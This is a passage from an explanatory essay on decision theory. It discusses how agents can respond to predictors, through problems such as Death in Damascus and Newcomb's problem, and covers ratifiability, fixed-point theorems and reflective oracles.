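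Scriven compared this to Gödel's theorem, which shows that certain formal systems always leave some formula unprovable, however much one strengthens them. Learning more about a person makes new forecasts possible, but if he learns the same things, he can defy those forecasts too. Scriven thought this was compatible with determinism, since an observer could still explain the choice afterward. He also noted that a person with only two options can't defy two predictors who disagree, because one of them has to be right.

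Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found that Scriven's proof tacitly assumes that both the predictor and the person can finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what the person will do, including the person's own calculation of the forecast, and the person has to repeat the predictor's calculation. How much calculation each of them needs therefore depends on how much the other can do. If only the predictor finishes, the person doesn't learn the forecast in time to defy it. If the predictor doesn't finish, he can only guess, and his failure may just mean that he needed a faster computer.

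Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that the predictor and the person could both finish their calculations. They accepted that for any predictor, there could be a person able to escape him. But it doesn't follow that one person could escape every possible predictor, because a more powerful one might foresee that person's choice. Giving the person unlimited time to calculate doesn't help, since the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then both might calculate forever. Gibbard's two robots, each trying to predict the other's foot, are in the same position.

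This reply is convincing, and it implies that a designer should check whether the program can see or recompute the forecast before it has to act. Nobody can simply stipulate that Death predicts the program accurately if the program has Death's forecasting software and enough time to run it, but the stipulation causes no problem if the program has neither.

A predictor is harder to defy when it announces the probability of each act instead of naming the act someone will choose. Scriven thought that people could falsify these forecasts just as easily. If the forecast is that someone will pick from the first half of a list r% of the time, he can do so (100 − r)% of the time. But this fails when r is 50, because he then does what was forecast.

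An agent can defy every forecast only if its response to the forecast jumps at some point. Let g(x) be the probability that the agent stays after hearing that it will stay with probability x. Since g(x) is between 0 and 1, the difference g(x) − x is at least zero when x is 0 and at most zero when x is 1. If g is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some x from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. An agent can avoid this by, for example, always staying if x is below one half and always fleeing otherwise.

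### What the story leaves out

A story can be consistent but incomplete. *Death in Damascus*, an online article about the problem, asks how Death decides whom to warn. He can't warn everyone who is about to die, because a man due to die in Damascus might, if warned, ride to Aleppo, where nothing would harm him. The warning would then be false.

The article describes two rules Death might follow. Under both, he checks each day whether warning a person would lead to that person's death the next day. If so, he gives the warning, and if not, he stays silent. Under Rule K, a person he doesn't warn may still die. Under Rule L, Death kills only people he has warned.

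Suppose that a fatal accident awaits the man in Damascus on 1 day in 1,000 and in Aleppo on 1 day in 2,000, independently, and that he leaves Damascus only if warned. His daily chance of dying is then about:

| Policy when warned | Rule K | Rule L |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Flee | 0.15% | 0.05% |

A man who flees when warned gets a warning only if an accident awaits him in Aleppo. Under Rule K, the accidents in Damascus still kill him, but without warning, so he would do better to stay. Under Rule L, those accidents no longer happen, so he would do better to flee. Better still, the article suggests, he could go somewhere very safe, such as near the emergency room of a well-managed hospital. If he doesn't know which rule Death follows, he has to give each a probability, and with the usual payoffs and fare, he should flee if he thinks Rule K is less than about 45% likely.

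A man who has been warned will die under either rule. His policy affects only how often he gets a warning, so the missing rule matters to someone who evaluates policies from before the warning, as updateless theorists do. The causalist starts from the warning and asks where the danger is now. Under both rules, it is in whichever city he is disposed to go to, so he still wavers. Whether a story is incomplete can therefore depend on the theory, and one can check by filling the gap in different ways and seeing whether the theory's answer changes.

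Newcomb's problem also needs a rule for participants who randomize. In an endnote to his 1969 paper, Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for them. Neal finds this unmotivated, and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms. He mentions Aaronson's alternative, in which the predictor fills the box with the probability that the participant takes only that box. He also considers counting a prediction as correct if it matches the choice the participant was more likely to make.

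These rules lead to very different payoffs. Suppose a participant takes only the opaque box with probability 0.51:

| What the predictor does | Average payoff | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the box empty for anyone who randomizes | $490 | Always take one box |
| Fills the box with probability 0.51 | $510,490 | Always take one box |
| Forecasts the likelier act | $1,000,490 | Take one box about half the time |

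Neal thinks the gap seldom matters in the standard problem, because the usual arguments support one option outright and give participants no reason to randomize. It matters a lot in the travel-cost problem, because randomizing helps the man only if Death can't predict the result.

### Accuracy that doesn't apply to the agent

Describing the predictor's method may also show that it could not predict the agents in the story with the stated accuracy. Neal argues this for Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem, in which the predictor is right 80% of the time. The opaque box holds $100 or nothing, and the transparent box is empty. Before opening the opaque box, the participant must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

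A causalist who plans both steps together has two plans to consider:

| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | 75 | 75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "wrong" | 175 | −25 |

Each plan that involves betting "right" pays $50 less than one of these, whatever the forecast was. Taking both boxes is better if the participant thinks the predictor probably predicted she would take one. But deciding to take both makes a one-box forecast less likely, and deciding to take one makes it more likely, so she keeps changing her mind.

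Neal imagines that she has a button that switches a display between "1" and "2", and her choice is whatever the display shows when time runs out. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, but she can't tell exactly when they will end. As she switches back and forth, the outcome depends on when she last presses the button. If the predictor can't foresee that timing, her choice is unrelated to the forecast. She thinks each forecast equally likely at the balance point, so she should expect the predictor to be right only half the time. To be right 80% of the time, the predictor would have to foresee even things like a distracting thought about dinner. Neal concludes that nobody could set up this problem without simulating participants' thoughts in detail.

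The same argument applies to a human in the travel-cost problem who wavers until his time runs out. Suppose he ends up staying with probability 0.55, and Death predicts that he will stay with the same probability, but independently of his final change of mind. The forecast is then right only 50.5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts 60% of people correctly must be relying on others who decide more steadily, so the man can't assume that the figure applies to him. Wavering doesn't make a program harder to predict if the predictor has its code, inputs and seed, because she can reproduce the wavering too.

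Yudkowsky and Soares similarly call the problem of a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer "badly confused". If everybody in the story followed evidential theory, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The evidentialist's figures must therefore come from people who decide differently, and she must be unaware of this. Before using a figure for a predictor's accuracy, one should ask whether it would still hold for agents who reason in the way under discussion.

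If the predictor does simulate the participant's thoughts, and she can't tell whether she is the simulation, the insurance problem gains a stable answer. Neal finds that taking one box and betting "right" is then the only ratifiable plan, and it is worth nearly $125. But both of the Damascus man's pure acts remain unstable, even when the story describes the predictor's method in full. If he has settled on staying, fleeing looks better by 9 if he is the original and by 10 if he is the copy. If he has settled on fleeing, staying looks better by 11 or 10.

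### Why a smooth forecast leaves a stable policy

A problem with no stable pure act can still have a stable mixture. Bell and colleagues prove that at least one ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the agent's policy.

The proof also looks for a fixed point, but among policies instead of forecasts. For each policy q, let B(q) be the set of policies that would do best if the predictor went on behaving as she does when the agent follows q. The policy q is ratifiable if it belongs to B(q). In the travel-cost problem with a sampling predictor, where q is the probability of staying, the sets are:

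| q | B(q) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.55 | Only "always stay" (a probability of 1) |
| Exactly 0.55 | Every policy from 0 to 1 |
| Above 0.55 | Only "always flee" (a probability of 0) |

On a graph with q along the bottom and B(q) up the side, the line for B(q) runs along the top until q reaches 0.55, drops straight to the bottom, and continues along the bottom. A diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right marks the points where a policy is a best reply to itself. The diagonal has to cross the line for B(q), and it does so on the vertical part, at 0.55.

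Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 theorem extends this idea to any number of acts. It requires that every policy have at least one best reply, and that any mixture of best replies to a policy also be a best reply to it. It also requires that if a series of policies approaches some final policy, and their best replies approach some final reply, then that reply is best against the final policy. Continuity guarantees this last condition, because the payoffs can't suddenly change at the end of the series.

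Bell and colleagues expect many real environments to be continuous. A predictor with a program's source code may be unable to work out its exact probabilities, but she can always estimate them by running it. If Death runs one copy of the man's program and goes where that copy goes, the ratifiable probability of staying in Damascus is 0.55. If he runs three copies and follows the majority, he is in Damascus with probability 3q² − 2q³, where q is the man's probability of staying. The man's two acts are equally good when Death's probability of being in Damascus is 0.55, which happens when q is about 0.533. More runs bring the ratifiable probability closer to one half, but a stable policy always exists.

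The theorem doesn't guarantee that the stable policy is good, or that there is only one. In an example from Bell and colleagues, an agent and an opponent with the same policy each get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable.

The theorem also doesn't help a causalist who faces an act predictor. In that case, the model assigns each act its evidential value, so the policy of always staying counts as ratifiable. But a causalist who holds Death's location fixed would still prefer to flee.

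### When the forecast jumps

A threshold predictor breaks the continuity condition. Suppose Death breaks ties toward Damascus. Near one half, the values are:

| Probability of staying | Death's location | Value of staying | Value of fleeing | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | Aleppo | 10 | −1 | 4.39 |
| 0.50 | Damascus | 0 | 9 | 4.50 |
| 0.51 | Damascus | 0 | 9 | 4.41 |

The best reply is to stay if q is below one half and to flee otherwise. On the graph, the line for B(q) now jumps from top to bottom with no vertical part, and the diagonal passes through the gap. "Always stay" is the best reply to q = 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999, but not to q = 0.5, so the limit condition fails. No policy is ratifiable, but the even mixture is still the best policy and earns 4.5.

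Changing what Death does at the tie restores stability. Let t be the probability that he goes to Damascus when q is exactly one half. Staying is then worth 10(1 − t) and fleeing 10t − 1, and these are equal only if t = 0.55. If Death tossed a fair coin at the tie, staying would be worth 5 and fleeing 4, so the man would still have no ratifiable policy. But the value of the even mixture doesn't depend on t:

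½ × 10(1 − t) + ½ × (10t − 1) = 4.5

The rule for ties therefore decides whether a stable policy exists, but it doesn't affect which policy is best or what that policy earns. It would be strange to call the problem confused when t is 1 and sound when t is 0.55, since the man should adopt the same policy and can expect the same result in both cases.

The reflective oracle that Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used to forecast a contrary program relies on the same fix, since it may answer at random when a program's probability equals the threshold. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) proves that such an oracle exists by showing that probabilities can be assigned self-consistently to the oracle's answers and the programs' outputs.

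The oracle's answer is fixed above and below the threshold. At the threshold, the oracle may randomize with any probability, which restores the vertical part of the graph. The proof needs a version of Kakutani's theorem for infinitely many dimensions because there are infinitely many programs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* uses a similar construction.

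A jump can also leave a problem with no best policy. Suppose Newcomb's predictor predicts whichever act is more likely, and predicts two boxes if there is a tie. A participant who takes one box with probability 0.51 gets $1,000,490 on average. With probability 0.501, the average is $1,000,499. Moving closer to one half always earns slightly more, but at exactly one half the opaque box is empty and the average falls to $500. In practice, the participant can choose a probability slightly above one half and lose only a few dollars.

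### A Death who is better at foreseeing indecision

Stability is harder to restore in a case that Schwarz describes. Death foresees a firm decision only 60% of the time. But if the man remains undecided and something other than deliberation settles where he goes, Death always foresees the result. With the fare included, the man's position is:

| The man's state | Value of that state | Value of the best alternative |
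|---|---|---|
| Decided to stay | 4 | 5 (fleeing) |
| Decided to flee | 3 | 6 (staying) |
| Undecided, with a 0.55 chance of staying | −0.45 | 4.5 (either city) |

Skyrms's model of deliberation would make the undecided state an equilibrium, because it values that state as the average of the values of staying and fleeing. Schwarz rejects this average, as he did for Ahmed's story, because an undecided man is certain to die. So none of the three states is stable.

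Gallow, commenting on Schwarz's post, replied that the deliberational causalist shouldn't treat indecision as an option. Suppose travel is free and remaining undecided is a third option, worth 0 wherever Death is. By Brouwer's theorem, the enlarged problem still has an equilibrium, in which the man gives each city a probability of one half and indecision zero. But a man with those probabilities is undecided, so the theory would both require and forbid indecision. Gallow avoids the contradiction by counting only the two cities as options, and regards the theory's sensitivity to what counts as an option as a reason to be unhappy with it.

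Schwarz agreed that indecision isn't a further option, but held that it can still be the solution to a decision problem. If a theory allows an agent to end up undecided, it has to account for what happens to undecided agents. Gallow's equilibrium exists only if one values indecision as a mixture of the two cities, which ignores that Death punishes indecision.

Schwarz has the stronger argument if the theory is supposed to guide behavior, because the man will go somewhere even if "undecided" isn't on his list of options. A designer can't avoid the issue either. A predictor could easily be better at foreseeing how a program breaks ties than at foreseeing its firm decisions, because those decisions may depend on inputs that nobody can foresee, while the rule for ties may be as simple as taking the first option on the list.

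The case also passes the earlier checks. The man doesn't see the forecast, so one of the two entries is correct, and the story specifies how well Death foresees both decisions and indecision. A program with a known rule for ties avoids the objection that no one could foresee a wavering human so well. The missing equilibrium is therefore a problem for the theory and a test of the four responses Schwarz lists.

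One response is to accept that everything the man could do is irrational. Schwarz called this odd in his earlier post, *Dicing with death*. It is also unhelpful, because it classes a decision that gives the man a 40% chance of living as irrational, along with indecision, which is sure to kill him. And adding that the man is perfectly rational would make the story contradictory, since he has to end up in one of these states.

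Another response is to require ratifiability only in problems that have an equilibrium. In other problems, decision theory would neither forbid nor permit any option. The man would no longer face a dilemma, but the theory would also give him no reason to make up his mind.

What rationality requires might instead be indeterminate, so that going to Aleppo is neither definitely permitted nor definitely forbidden. If every reasonable way of making the requirements precise allowed at least one of the cities and ruled out indecision, the man would still definitely have to decide, even if it remained indeterminate which city he may choose. But a defender of this view would have to explain which ways of making the requirements precise are reasonable.

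The remaining response is to add a backup rule for choosing among the unstable states. Schwarz finds it tempting to say that the man should just pick a city, and that either will do when travel is free. Whichever he picks, he will think the other would have given him a 60% chance of living, but he knows he would have thought the same after the opposite choice. When travel has a fare, the two choices are no longer symmetric. Deciding to stay falls short of the alternative by 1 and deciding to flee by 3, so he should stay under a rule that minimizes the shortfall.

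A backup rule is the only one of the four that gives a program an action to take. But it weakens the argument for insisting on ratifiability in other cases. If the man may choose an unratifiable city to escape certain death, defenders of the maxim need to explain why he may not do the same to escape torture in Homs.
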